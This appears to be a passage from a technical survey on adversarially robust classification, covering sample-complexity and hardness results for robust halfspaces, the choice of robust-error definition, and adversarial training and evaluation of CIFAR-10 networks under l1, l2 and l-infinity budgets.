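The √d penalty depends on the data as well as the norm. Schmidt and colleagues study a second model in which every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough without an adversary. Under an l-infinity budget r that is a constant fraction of τ, linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. But if r is below 1, a classifier can undo the attack by first rounding every feature back to +1 or −1, so one example is enough.

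After rounding, an l_p budget of radius r allows at most r^p flips, as with the binary features discussed earlier. With 3,072 features and τ = d^(−1/4), the classifier learned from one example can withstand about 45 flips at a robust error of 1%. That is a radius of 6.7 in l2, 45 in l1 and about 2,000 at p = 1/2.

Schmidt and colleagues checked the prediction on real images. On handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples a network needed for l-infinity robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where most pixel values are intermediate. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did, as expected if robustness takes more data.

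### Which label should the altered input have?

All the results so far compare the prediction for the altered input z with the label of the original input x. There is another reasonable definition. Suppose a true concept c assigns the correct label to every possible input, including altered ones. We can then count an error only if the classifier is wrong about z itself:

$$\Pr_x\left[\exists z\in B(x): h(z)\ne c(x)\right]\quad\text{or}\quad \Pr_x\left[\exists z\in B(x): h(z)\ne c(z)\right].$$

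Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the first "constant in the ball" and the second "exact in the ball". The two agree whenever no allowed change alters the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, argue that this is usually true for images and voices.

The two definitions of robust error can give very different results on bit strings. Suppose a concept is positive when three particular bits are all 1, all strings are equally likely, and the adversary can flip one bit. Under the original-label definition, the true concept has a robust error of 50%, because it fails on the one eighth of strings that are positive and the three eighths that are one flip away from positive. A classifier that always answers "negative" has an error of only 12.5%. Under the true-concept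 definition, the concept itself always has zero error. Once the budget is large enough to reach every string, a constant classifier does best under the original-label definition, while only the exact concept avoids error under the true-concept definition.

The choice of definition depends on whether the manipulation changes the correct label. A borrower who edits an application is as creditworthy as before, so the original label is still correct. If someone adds strokes to a handwritten 3 until it is an 8, the correct label becomes 8. Under the second definition, some answers marked wrong in Bartoldson and colleagues' study would also count as correct, because they matched what the altered image had come to look like. But a learner usually cannot calculate error under this definition, even on its own training set, because the training data contain labels only for unaltered inputs.

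### One flipped bit

Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, under the true-concept definition, distribution-free robust learning is impossible for almost every class if an adversary can flip even one bit of the input. The exceptions are classes with one function and classes with two functions that disagree on every input.

The simplest example has two candidate concepts, "answer with the first bit" and "answer with the second bit". If the first two bits are always equal in the data, both concepts give every training example the same label, so the learner can't tell them apart however much data it sees. After the adversary flips one of the two bits, the concepts disagree, and any answer is wrong under one of them. If a coin toss decides which concept is true, the learner's robust error is at least 50% on average. For other classes, the proof uses two concepts that agree on one string but disagree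 on a neighbouring one, with the data concentrated around the first string.

This result is compatible with the previous section, where every class of finite VC dimension was robustly learnable under every distribution, because the two results set different targets for the learner. Consider the same data under the original-label definition, with strings that start 00 and 11 equally common. One flip can turn either kind into a string that starts 01 or 10. Whatever label a classifier gives that string is wrong for one of the two kinds, so the lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a constant classifier achieves. The agnostic guarantee therefore doesn't ensure an error below 50%, and the realizable guarantee doesn't cover this distribution.

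Under the true-concept definition, the true concept has zero error on this data, and the theorem measures the learner against that standard. Montasser and colleagues' method assigns a training example's label to every point in its ball. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) points out that, under the true-concept definition, this method would require labels the learner has never seen. If the data distribution places every example far enough from the true boundary, the two definitions coincide and the earlier guarantees apply to both.

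### How many flips smooth data can tolerate

The data distribution in that example is artificial, since two of the bits always match unless an adversary changes one. Harder cases exist even when all strings are equally likely. A monotone conjunction, one of the simplest concepts in learning theory, is positive when every bit in some chosen set is 1. Gourdeau proved that if an adversary can flip k bits, learning monotone conjunctions takes more than 2^(κk) examples for any κ below 2, once k is large enough.

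For k = 10, take two conjunctions of 20 bits each, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies each with probability about one in a million. With 131,000 examples, there is a 78% chance that every label is negative under both, in which case the learner has no information about which conjunction is the true one. More than half of all strings have at least ten 1s among the 20 bits of the second conjunction, and ten flips can turn the rest into 1s. The resulting string satisfies the second conjunction and almost never the first. Any learner's robust error therefore averages more than 20%. The same lower bound applies to every class that contains these conjunctions, including halfspaces on bit strings.

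If the budget k is a constant multiple of log d, then 2^(κk) is a power of d. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that monotone conjunctions are learnable from a polynomial number of examples at this budget if the distribution is smooth, meaning that flipping one bit of a string changes its probability by at most a fixed factor α. This condition excludes the distribution in which two bits are always identical.

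The learner starts with all d bits in its conjunction and drops every bit that is 0 in some positive example. If the true conjunction is short, with length at most of order log d, positive examples are common enough for the learner to recover it exactly. If it is longer, the learner may keep too many bits, but this rarely causes errors, because nearly every string has so many 0s among the relevant bits that log d flips cannot make it positive. The learner is therefore right to answer "negative" throughout the ball around such a string.

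The polynomial in Gourdeau's proof has a high degree. When all strings are equally likely, the number of examples grows as roughly (1/ε)^22, so a tolerance of 10% would take more than 10^22 examples. A more careful calculation for that distribution would presumably give a much smaller number.

The limit of order log d also holds for decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules where the first rule that applies determines the label, if each rule tests a fixed number of bits. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) also treats the number of flips as the basic quantity. The limit does not apply to parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s in a chosen set of bits is odd. One flip can change the label of any string, but under smooth distributions a learner can identify the function exactly and so label every altered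 string correctly, whatever the budget.

### Continuous data and extra queries

Diochnos and colleagues found that learning halfspaces on Gaussian data can require even more examples. The number must be exponential in the dimension d if the learner has to withstand perturbations within every l2 budget that grows more slowly than the typical length of an input.

The reason is that small error regions expand quickly in high dimensions. Suppose each feature is standard normal and the learned halfspace disagrees with the true one on one input in a million. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all inputs lie within an l2 distance of 4.75 of that error region. With 3,072 features, a typical input has length 55, so this distance is less than 9% of it. To withstand a perturbation budget of that size, the learner must place the boundary very precisely.

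Schmidt and colleagues' l-infinity result, also for Gaussian data, is far milder. Their inputs form two groups with few points between them, and an altered input keeps its original label. Here the inputs form a single group that spans the boundary, and the learner has to classify altered inputs correctly on both sides of it.

Letting a learner make queries can help, but only if the queries are strong enough. Gourdeau studied learners that may query the true labels of strings near their training examples. For conjunctions, the number of these queries needed still grows exponentially with the number of bits the adversary can flip. With a stronger kind of query, the learner asks whether its current classifier agrees with the true concept everywhere within some distance of a training example, and receives a counterexample if it doesn't. If that distance is smaller than the adversary's budget,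 distribution-free learning is still impossible for monotone conjunctions and every class that contains them. If the distance equals the budget, distribution-free learning becomes possible for many classes, including halfspaces on bit strings. For halfspaces on real-valued features, there is no bound on the number of queries needed unless the adversary works with finite precision.

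## The computing time needed to find a robust classifier

The bounds in the last two sections are on the number of examples. They treat RERM as a single step, although carrying it out can be the harder part. Suppose there is no adversary, and we want the halfspace with the fewest errors on 1,000 examples with ten features. Halfspaces can split 1,000 points in ten dimensions in about 5 × 10²³ ways, so a computer that checked a billion splits a second would need about 17 million years to check them all. Faster methods exist, but their speed depends on whether the best halfspace makes no errors, random errors, or errors in an arbitrary pattern.

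### Halfspaces with no robust errors

A halfspace with weights w and cutoff t robustly classifies the example (x, y) correctly when y(w·x − t) > r‖w‖_q. If some halfspace satisfies this condition for every training example, finding one is a convex problem, because the average of two solutions is also a solution.

Under an l-infinity budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Adding a variable u_i for each feature, with u_i at least w_i and at least −w_i, turns the conditions into a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. Under an l1 budget, a single extra variable, at least as large as every absolute weight, also gives a linear program. This program covers every p below 1 too, since halfspaces have the same robust errors for those p as for l1. Under an l2 budget, the hard-margin SVM, which allows no errors, finds a solution.

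Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan gave a polynomial-time algorithm for l-infinity in 2019. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, extended this to a much wider range of perturbation sets. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Propose some weights w.
2. For each training example, look for an allowed change that makes w wrong. If there is none for any example, stop.
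3. Otherwise, take the altered input z that w got wrong. Every valid solution must get z right, so discard all the weights that get it wrong, and propose new weights from the rest.

The ellipsoid method, a standard way of choosing the proposals, takes on the order of d²b rounds, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the data and the solution. The second step is easy for l_p budgets because the dual-norm formula gives the worst change. It is also easy for a Hamming budget on pixel values between 0 and 1, because the worst change alters the k pixels where an alteration does the most damage, and sorting finds them.

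The perturbation set need not be convex, since only its convex hull matters for halfspaces. The algorithm needs a separation oracle, a procedure that either confirms that a point lies in this hull or returns a hyperplane separating the point from the hull. Montasser and colleagues also proved a near converse, that anyone who can efficiently compute the robust errors of halfspaces can efficiently build an approximate separation oracle. The requirement is therefore close to the weakest possible.

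### Random label noise

Suppose a halfspace with no robust errors exists, but each label in the data has been flipped with probability η < 1/2. The conditions above contradict each other, so the linear program has no solution. The usual remedy is to minimise a convex loss such as the hinge loss, which is 1 − s/r for an example whose signed margin s is below r, and 0 otherwise.

Label noise makes the hinge loss penalise a halfspace for being far from points it classifies correctly. If each label is flipped with probability η = 10%, an input at distance 5r on the correct side has loss 0 when its label is right and 6 when it is flipped, for an average of 0.6. An input at distance r averages only 0.2. Montasser and colleagues change the slopes so that the loss keeps falling slowly beyond r, below zero. If it falls at a rate of 0.9/r up to r and 0.1/r beyond, the average is 0.18 at both distances.

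Minimising this loss takes polynomial time for every l_p norm with p from 1 to infinity, and therefore for halfspaces under smaller p as well. The robust error is at most η + ε at a radius slightly below r. The η term is unavoidable because flipped labels count as errors. The computing time also grows as the noise rate approaches 1/2.

### Errors in any pattern

The agnostic setting is much harder because the learner has to choose which examples to misclassify, and the label errors may be arranged to mislead it. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, study proper learners for p of at least 2. They fix the cutoff at 0 and scale the inputs to have l_p size at most 1, and γ is the radius of the budget after scaling. Since the exact problem is intractable, they measure the learner's robust error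 at the smaller radius (1 − ν)γ and allow it to be a small factor, say 1.1, times the lowest robust error at γ, plus ε.

The first step is to scale the weights to dual norm 1, which turns robust learning into learning with a margin of γ. This makes it possible to use online learners, which receive examples one at a time and correct their weights after each failure.

Under l2, a simple online learner works. Whenever the weights w fail to classify (x, y) with margin (1 − ν)γ, the learner adds νγyx to them, then rescales them to length 1 if they are longer. Suppose some w* of length 1 classifies every example correctly with margin γ. Each correction reduces the squared distance between w and w* by at least ν²γ², and this squared distance starts at 1, so there can be at most M = 1/(ν²γ²) failures. For larger finite p, Diakonikolas and colleagues use an algorithm by Gentile whose limit on failures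 is of order (p − 1)/(ν²γ²).

This limit assumes that w* gets every example right, which is false in the agnostic setting. The reduction avoids the problem by guessing:

1. Start with an empty list and run the online learner on it to get weights w.
2. Find the training examples on which w fails. If there are none, return w. Otherwise toss a coin, and return w if it lands heads.
3. If it lands tails, add one of these failures, chosen at random, to the list, and run the online learner again. Stop after M + 1 additions.

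If w makes more than 1.1 times as many errors as the best halfspace w*, then w* gets at least 1/11 of w's failures right. With the coin toss, each round therefore has at least a 1/22 chance of adding an example that w* gets right. The online learner cannot fail on M + 1 such examples, so if every round adds one, the process must stop before adding M + 1 of them, at weights that are good enough. Repeating the process about 22^(M+1) times makes at least one such run likely, and the learner keeps the weights with the fewest errors on the training data.

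With ν fixed at 0.1, the running times are

$$2^{O(1/\gamma^2)}\,\mathrm{poly}(d/\varepsilon)\ \text{ for fixed } p\ge 2,\qquad d^{\,O(1/\gamma^2)}\,\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)\ \text{ for l-infinity.}$$

The number of features d moves into the base because the l-infinity limit on failures is of order log d/(ν²γ²), and 22 to the power log d is a power of d. (The log d takes the place of p. When p is log d, the l_p size of a change is at most e times its l-infinity size.)

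The numbers of examples needed differ far less than the running times. They are of order p/(ε²ν²γ²) for lp and log d/(ε²ν²γ²) for l-infinity. With γ = 1/4, 3,072 features and both ε and ν at 0.1, these come to 320,000 for l2 and 1.3 million for l-infinity, ignoring constants, which is a fourfold difference. If we also set the constants in the exponents of the running times to 1, the exponential factor is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, for l2 and 3,072¹⁶, or about 6 × 10⁵⁵, for l-infinity, which is a difference of 51 orders of magnitude.

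Setting those constants to 1 greatly understates the running time. With ν = 0.1 and γ = 1/4, the simple l2 learner may fail up to 1,600 times, and the reduction would need about 10²¹⁴⁹ repetitions. The theorem describes how the time grows, but the algorithm is far too slow to run at these settings.

For l2, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) shows that allowing the learner's error to be of order α times the best reduces the exponent in the computing time from about 1/γ² to about 1/(αγ)², up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.1, an α of 5 reduces it from about 100 to about 4. Improper learners can achieve an exponent of about 1/γ, but the number of examples they need is then also exponential in 1/γ. These learners also have guarantees only for unaltered inputs, so they are not a substitute for learning a robust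 halfspace.

### Equal γ does not mean an equal budget

The comparison between l2 and l-infinity holds γ fixed, where γ is the perturbation radius divided by the largest possible input norm. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at 1 has an l-infinity norm of 1 and an l2 norm of 55.4. The standard l-infinity radius of 8/255 therefore gives γ = 0.031, while an l2 radius of 0.5 gives γ = 0.009. With the constants again set to 1, the exponential factor is about 10³⁵⁴³ for l-infinity and 10³⁶⁹⁹ for l2, which reverses their order at fixed γ.

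That order depends on the exact radii. The two factors are equal at an l2 radius of about 0.51, and at larger l2 radii l-infinity ranks as harder. At an l2 radius of 1.74, the smallest at which the l2 ball contains the l-infinity ball, γ is 0.031 for both and the l2 factor is only about 10³⁰⁶. In any case, these values of γ are too small for the algorithm to be useful. Once γ is below roughly 1/√d, which is 0.018 here, trying every way of splitting a suitable sample is asymptotically faster.

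### The refuted hypothesis

Diakonikolas and colleagues described l-infinity as provably harder than lp for any fixed p of at least 2. To show this, they proved a lower bound as well as an upper bound. For some small ν, no proper learner with an error factor of 1.5 can reduce the exponent of d below the order of 1/γ², regardless of how the rest of its running time depends on γ.

The proof converts a puzzle called Label Cover into a learning problem. In the puzzle, each of k items must be given a label so that the labels agree. Trying every combination takes time of order n^k, where n is the size of the puzzle. In the learning problem, each chosen label gets weight 1/k, and when labels agree, their weights add up in groups. For example, 100 items in groups of four give 25 weights of 0.04, which have a typical total of 0.2 when given random signs. Without agreement, the 100 weights of 0.01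 stay separate and the typical total is 0.1. A halfspace with the larger margin therefore reveals a solution to the puzzle. The margin γ is of order 1/√k, so k, and with it the exponent in the running time, is of order 1/γ².

This shows that learning is hard if the puzzle is hard, and the proof assumes the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH) to establish that the puzzle is hard. Gap-ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of clauses, each an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps, so the exponent must grow in proportion to n. Gap-ETH states that no algorithm this fast can even distinguish satisfiable formulas from those where every choice violates at least some fixed share of the clauses. An exact algorithm for 3-SAT would also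 distinguish these, so Gap-ETH implies ETH.

OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted ETH in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm with a machine-checked proof. Gap-ETH is therefore also false. The conversion from Label Cover is still correct, but the l-infinity lower bound assumed Gap-ETH, so it no longer proves that l-infinity is harder.

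The 2019 lower bound for l2 has the same problem, because it assumes the randomised version of ETH. Other results in that paper rest on different assumptions:

| Result for proper learners | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity: the exponent of d must be of order 1/γ² | Gap-ETH | premise false |
| l2: any constant error factor takes about 2^(1/γ²) | randomised ETH | premise false |
| l2: an error factor of exactly 1 cannot take f(1/γ) poly(d, 1/ε), for any function f | no comparably fast randomised algorithm finds k mutually connected points in a network | not refuted |
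| l2: no constant error factor in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ | NP ≠ RP | not refuted |

NP ≠ RP means that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT in polynomial time. The new algorithms are much slower than polynomial. Aaronson (2026) estimates that OpenAI's takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, which is barely below exponential. The assumption about networks now has less support, since ETH was one of the reasons to believe it, but a 2^(o(n)) algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself contradict the assumption.

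Most of the l2 bound can probably be kept. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a learner taking 2^((1/γ)^1.99) steps would solve a gap version of 3-SAT in about 2^(n^0.995) steps. This is impossible if 3-SAT on n variables, with a number of clauses proportional to n, takes more than 2^(n^0.999) steps, and an algorithm that needs exp(n/√log n) steps does not refute that assumption. The same assumption is not enough for the l-infinity bound, which excludes every exponent that grows more slowly than 1/γ².

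The refutation does not provide a faster learner either. These proofs turn 3-SAT into learning problems, and a fast learner would require turning learning problems into 3-SAT. The new algorithm also has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's best version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Both algorithms for robust halfspaces keep their guarantees, and the best running time known from this work is still worse for l-infinity at equal γ.

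### Exponents below 2

The reduction from online learning works for any p of at least 1, but the limit on failures gets worse when p is below 2. The l2 learner described above can be adapted by keeping the weights inside the dual-norm ball. The ideal weights can then be at a squared distance of up to d^(2/p−1) from zero, so the limit becomes d^(2/p−1)/(ν²γ²). At p = 1 the limit is d/(ν²γ²), and the running time is exponential in the number of features.

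Some growth of this kind is unavoidable at p = 1, even when γ is large. Suppose we have to divide d people into two teams, and each of many requests names one person for team A and another for team B. For a request that puts person i in A and person j in B, we create a positive example with 1/2 in position i, −1/2 in position j and 0 elsewhere, so its l1 size is 1. With γ = 0.9 and the largest absolute weight equal to 1, a halfspace robustly classifies this example correctly only if w_i is at least 0.8 and w_j is at most −0.8. The signs of the weights therefore define two teams, and the halfspace makes a robust error on every request that those teams do not satisfy. Conversely, given any division, a halfspace with weight 1 for each person in A and −1 for each person in B makes robust errors on exactly the requests that the division does not satisfy.

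Satisfying as many requests as possible is the maximum directed cut problem, which is NP-hard to approximate within some fixed percentage. So unless NP = RP, no proper learner with small enough error allowances runs in time polynomial in d, even at γ = 0.9. A radius allowance of 10% doesn't help, because the learner still has to get the signs right. The algorithms for l2 and l-infinity take polynomial time at the same γ, so l1 is the harder case for agnostic halfspaces with inputs scaled this way. The same examples are just as hard at p = 1/2.

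### Degree-2 polynomials

A degree-2 polynomial classifier adds squares and products of features to the score. Without an adversary, it is no harder to learn than a halfspace, since we can treat every square and product as a new feature and solve a linear program. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan proved that under l-infinity perturbations, finding a robust degree-2 classifier is intractable unless NP = RP, even when one with zero robust error exists. The refutation of ETH does not refute the assumption that NP ≠ RP.

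The second step of the halfspace algorithm shows where the difficulty comes from. It has to find the worst change within the ball, and for degree-2 scores that depends strongly on p:

- Under l-infinity, take a network of people and the score that subtracts δ_iδ_j for every connected pair. Its maximum over the ball of radius 1 is at a corner, where every δ_i is 1 or −1, and finding it means dividing the people so as to separate as many connected pairs as possible. This problem is NP-hard.
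- Under l1, add 2δ_iδ_j for every connected pair instead. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the maximum over the ball of radius 1 is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group in which everyone is connected to everyone else. Finding k is also NP-hard.
- Under l2, a standard optimisation method finds the worst change in polynomial time, to any desired precision. The algorithm of Montasser and colleagues then learns degree-2 classifiers efficiently when one with zero robust error exists.

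For p below 1 the search is hard even for scores that cause no trouble at any p of at least 1. Take positive whole numbers a₁, …, a_d and the score

$$f(\delta)=\sum_i\left(\frac{3\delta_i}{2a_i}-\frac{\delta_i^2}{2a_i^3}\right).$$

This function is concave, and maximising a concave function over a convex ball is easy. Maximising it over the p = 1/2 ball, where the square roots of the absolute changes may add up to at most B, is NP-hard. A change to feature i that uses u of the budget adds at most u to the score, and it adds exactly u only if u is 0 or a_i. The score can therefore reach B only if some of the numbers a_i add up to exactly B. With 3, 5 and 8 and a budget of 11, the attacker changes the first feature by 9 and the third by 64, which adds 3 and 8 to the score. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

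Here an attacker can quickly find a change that shifts the score by nearly the maximum amount, because each feature contributes to the score separately. In a neural network the features interact, so engineers rely on gradient-based searches that may miss the worst change.

A hard search does not always make learning hard, since a learner might choose a classifier that is easy to check. Diakonikolas and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that some learning problems are easy without an adversary and hard with one. The proofs of this rely on cryptographic assumptions and on problems built for the purpose, whereas degree-2 polynomials are a class people might use in practice.

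## Training and testing neural networks under each norm

RERM is out of reach for neural networks, because even the worst change to a single image is generally too hard to find. Adversarial training approximates RERM by solving

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le r} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

as well as it can. Here θ is the list of weights and L is a loss, a smooth measure of how badly the network does on a labelled image. Training alternates between two operations. An inner search looks for changes δ that raise the loss under the current weights, and an outer update then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With ten steps of inner search, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

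The inner search may miss the worst change, so a network with a low training loss may not be robust even on its training images. The guarantees for voting over RERM classifiers don't cover a single network trained this way.

### The inner step for each norm

The standard method for the inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. A small step v raises the loss by about g·v, so finding the best step of a given size, the one that raises the loss most, is the same problem as moving a halfspace's score as far as possible, with g in place of the weights. After each step, PGD projects the result, moving it to the nearest point in the ball. The table shows the best step of size 1 when g is (3, −4, 12).

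| Norm | Best step | Predicted rise in loss | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (1, −1, 1) | 19 | cut each coordinate's change back to at most r |
| l2 | (0.23, −0.31, 0.92) | 13 | shrink the whole change to length r |
| l1 | (0, 0, 1) | 12 | reduce every coordinate's change by the same amount, stopping at 0 |

The l-infinity step uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Goodfellow and colleagues' altered photograph was made with one such step, as large as the budget allowed. PGD takes several smaller steps because the linear approximation is accurate only near the current point.

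The l1 step changes one coordinate at a time, which is very slow for an image with 3,072 coordinates. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, instead changed a fixed share of the coordinates at once, choosing those with the largest gradient entries. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed that the limits on pixel values partly justify this. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so when one reaches the end of that range, the attacker moves to the coordinate with the next largest gradient entry and continues until the budget runs out. At an l1 radius of 12, the best step changes more than 24 coordinates on average if pixel values are spread evenly over the range.

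For p below 1, the linear approximation gives the same single-coordinate step as in l1, but projection is less stable because the ball is not convex. At p = 1/2 and radius 1, the point (1, 1) has two nearest points in the ball, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A shift to (1.01, 1) makes (1, 0) the only nearest point, and a shift to (1, 1.01) makes it (0, 1). A Hamming budget of k pixels has the same problem. Projection is easy to compute, since it keeps the k largest changes and undoes the rest, but a tiny difference in size can replace one changed pixel with another. The search can then get stuck on a poor set of pixels because no small step leads to a better one.

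### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under every attack they try. A better attack might cause more errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for l-infinity and l2 robustness, uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one searches at random without gradients. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network. It has no l1 leaderboard, so the l1 figure below comes from Croce and Hein, who built an l1 version of AutoAttack and ran it on 1,000 test images.

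| Budget | Network | Year | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| l2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 2024 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| l1, 12 | ResNet-18 | 2021 | 87.1% | 60.3% |

The first two rows were still at the top of the leaderboard in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed it, and no model on it was newer than 2024. These scores can't be used to rank the norms by difficulty, because the radii are not equally strict and the l1 network is older and much smaller than the other two.

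*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies an adversarially trained network without changing its weights. Before each activation function, it replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average. Small variations around the average carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. This change raised the l-infinity record from 73.7% to 75.3% and the l2 record from 85.0% to 87.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The replaced values pass no gradient back to the image, which can hinder gradient-based attacks, so the attack that needs no gradients is an especially important part of the test here.

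Robust networks still classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture and found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points for l-infinity and 3.5 for l2. The l2 gap is smaller partly because an l2 radius of 0.5 is a weaker threat. Larger networks have helped, but Bartoldson and colleagues, who predicted the plateau near 90% for l-infinity, also found that earlier leading methods used more computing than their robustness required.

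### Changing a few pixels

Sparse attacks usually count pixels instead of coordinates, so changing one pixel can alter all three of its colour values. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels to any colour. Nine networks trained against l-infinity or l2 attacks had robust accuracies of 3% to 12%. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 6% when the attacker could change five pixels.

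Two networks trained on sparse changes did better. One used standard adversarial training and kept 34.8% accuracy. The other, sTRADES, kept 58.0% using a loss that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stable predictions under attack. Combining the new attack with the three older ones lowered these figures to 31.9% and 56.3%.

Gradients predict the effect of sparse changes poorly, because turning a black pixel white goes far beyond the range where the linear approximation is accurate. In the nine networks trained against l-infinity or l2, the predicted effect of changing one more pixel correlated only weakly with the true effect (0.10 to 0.28). In the two networks trained on sparse changes, the correlation was negative.

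The new attack therefore uses the gradient only to propose which pixels to change. It starts with 20 changed pixels, proposes swapping some for others, and keeps a swap only if it moves the network's output closer to an error. When the attack accepted every swap, as PGD does, it failed on 11 to 29 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images. A simple model explains the size of this effect. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful and an attack succeeds once its 20 pixels include ten of them. If the gradients give no information about which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every proposal needs at least 70 million steps on average, while one that swaps a single pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300.

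### How training for one norm carries over to others

Croce and Hein tested networks trained against different norms with the same l1 attacks:

| Trained against | Unaltered images | l1 radius 8 | l1 radius 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 87.1% | 70.6% | 60.3% |
| l2 | 91.5% | 44.2% | 26.9% |
| l-infinity | 88.7% | 16.0% | 4.9% |

An l1 budget of 12 lets an attacker move twelve pixel values across their full range. This change has an l2 length of about 3.5, seven times the usual l2 radius. It also moves each value 32 times as far as an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, so training on l-infinity attacks of that size includes no similar changes.

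*Auto-ART* (2026) found the same weakness in ten RobustBench models. Their robust accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower on average when the test used the worst norm for each model instead of l-infinity alone. Models trained against l-infinity were consistently weakest against l1.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, better training cannot remove the conflict. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with some probability of at least 1/2 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their sum has the same sign as y 99.9% of the time, so a classifier can rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones.

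An l-infinity adversary with radius 2η can move the centre of every weak feature from yη to −yη. An l1 adversary with radius 2 can reverse the strong feature. Positive examples after the l-infinity attack then have the same distribution as negative examples after the l1 attack, because in both groups the strong feature favours "positive" and the weak features are centred at −η. Any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other, and the same holds with the labels exchanged. The classifier's robust errors under the two budgets therefore average at least 50%, which is no better than ignoring the input.

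In the 100-feature example for halfspaces, changing the norm reversed the ranking of two classifiers. The new theorem is stronger because it covers every classifier, including non-linear ones. It also holds with p = 1/2 in place of l1, since reversing one feature is a perturbation of size 2 for every p. But the data are artificial, and Tramèr and Boneh do not take the theorem as evidence that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

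### Training against several norms

To measure the conflict between norms in practice, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity radius of 4/255 and an l1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Their "max" strategy searches for an adversarial image under each norm and trains on the one with the higher loss. Their "avg" strategy trains on both. They measured union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under attacks in every norm. Union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under the worst norm.

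The network trained only against l-infinity reached 71.0% in that norm but a union accuracy of 16.4%. Training only against l1 gave 66.2% in l1 and a union accuracy of 53.1%. The "max" strategy raised union accuracy to 61.1%. A single network that matched each of these two networks in its own norm could reach at most 66.2%, and only if the images they classified correctly overlapped as much as possible.

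An attacker might also combine the norms, for example by using half of each budget. This never helps against a linear classifier, because the combined effect on the score is a weighted average of the two separate effects. It lowered the "max" network's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which suggests that the network is roughly linear close to the images.

On handwritten digits, training against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together worked poorly, with a union accuracy of about 50%. The networks had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the l-infinity radius. Most pixels in these images are 0, so an l-infinity attack cannot raise them above this threshold. An l1 or l2 attack can, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD, the inner search used in training, found few harmful changes. Training therefore appeared to succeed until attacks that use no gradients broke the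 networks. This is gradient masking, in which harmful changes still exist but are hard to find using gradients.

Later methods changed how training combines the norms. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced multi steepest descent (MSD), which runs a single inner search and, at each iteration, takes whichever l1, l2 or l-infinity step raises the loss most. In Croce and Hein's tests, three networks trained against all three norms, including one trained with MSD, had l1 robust accuracies of 46.5% to 51.9% at radius 12, compared with 60.3% for their network trained only against l1.

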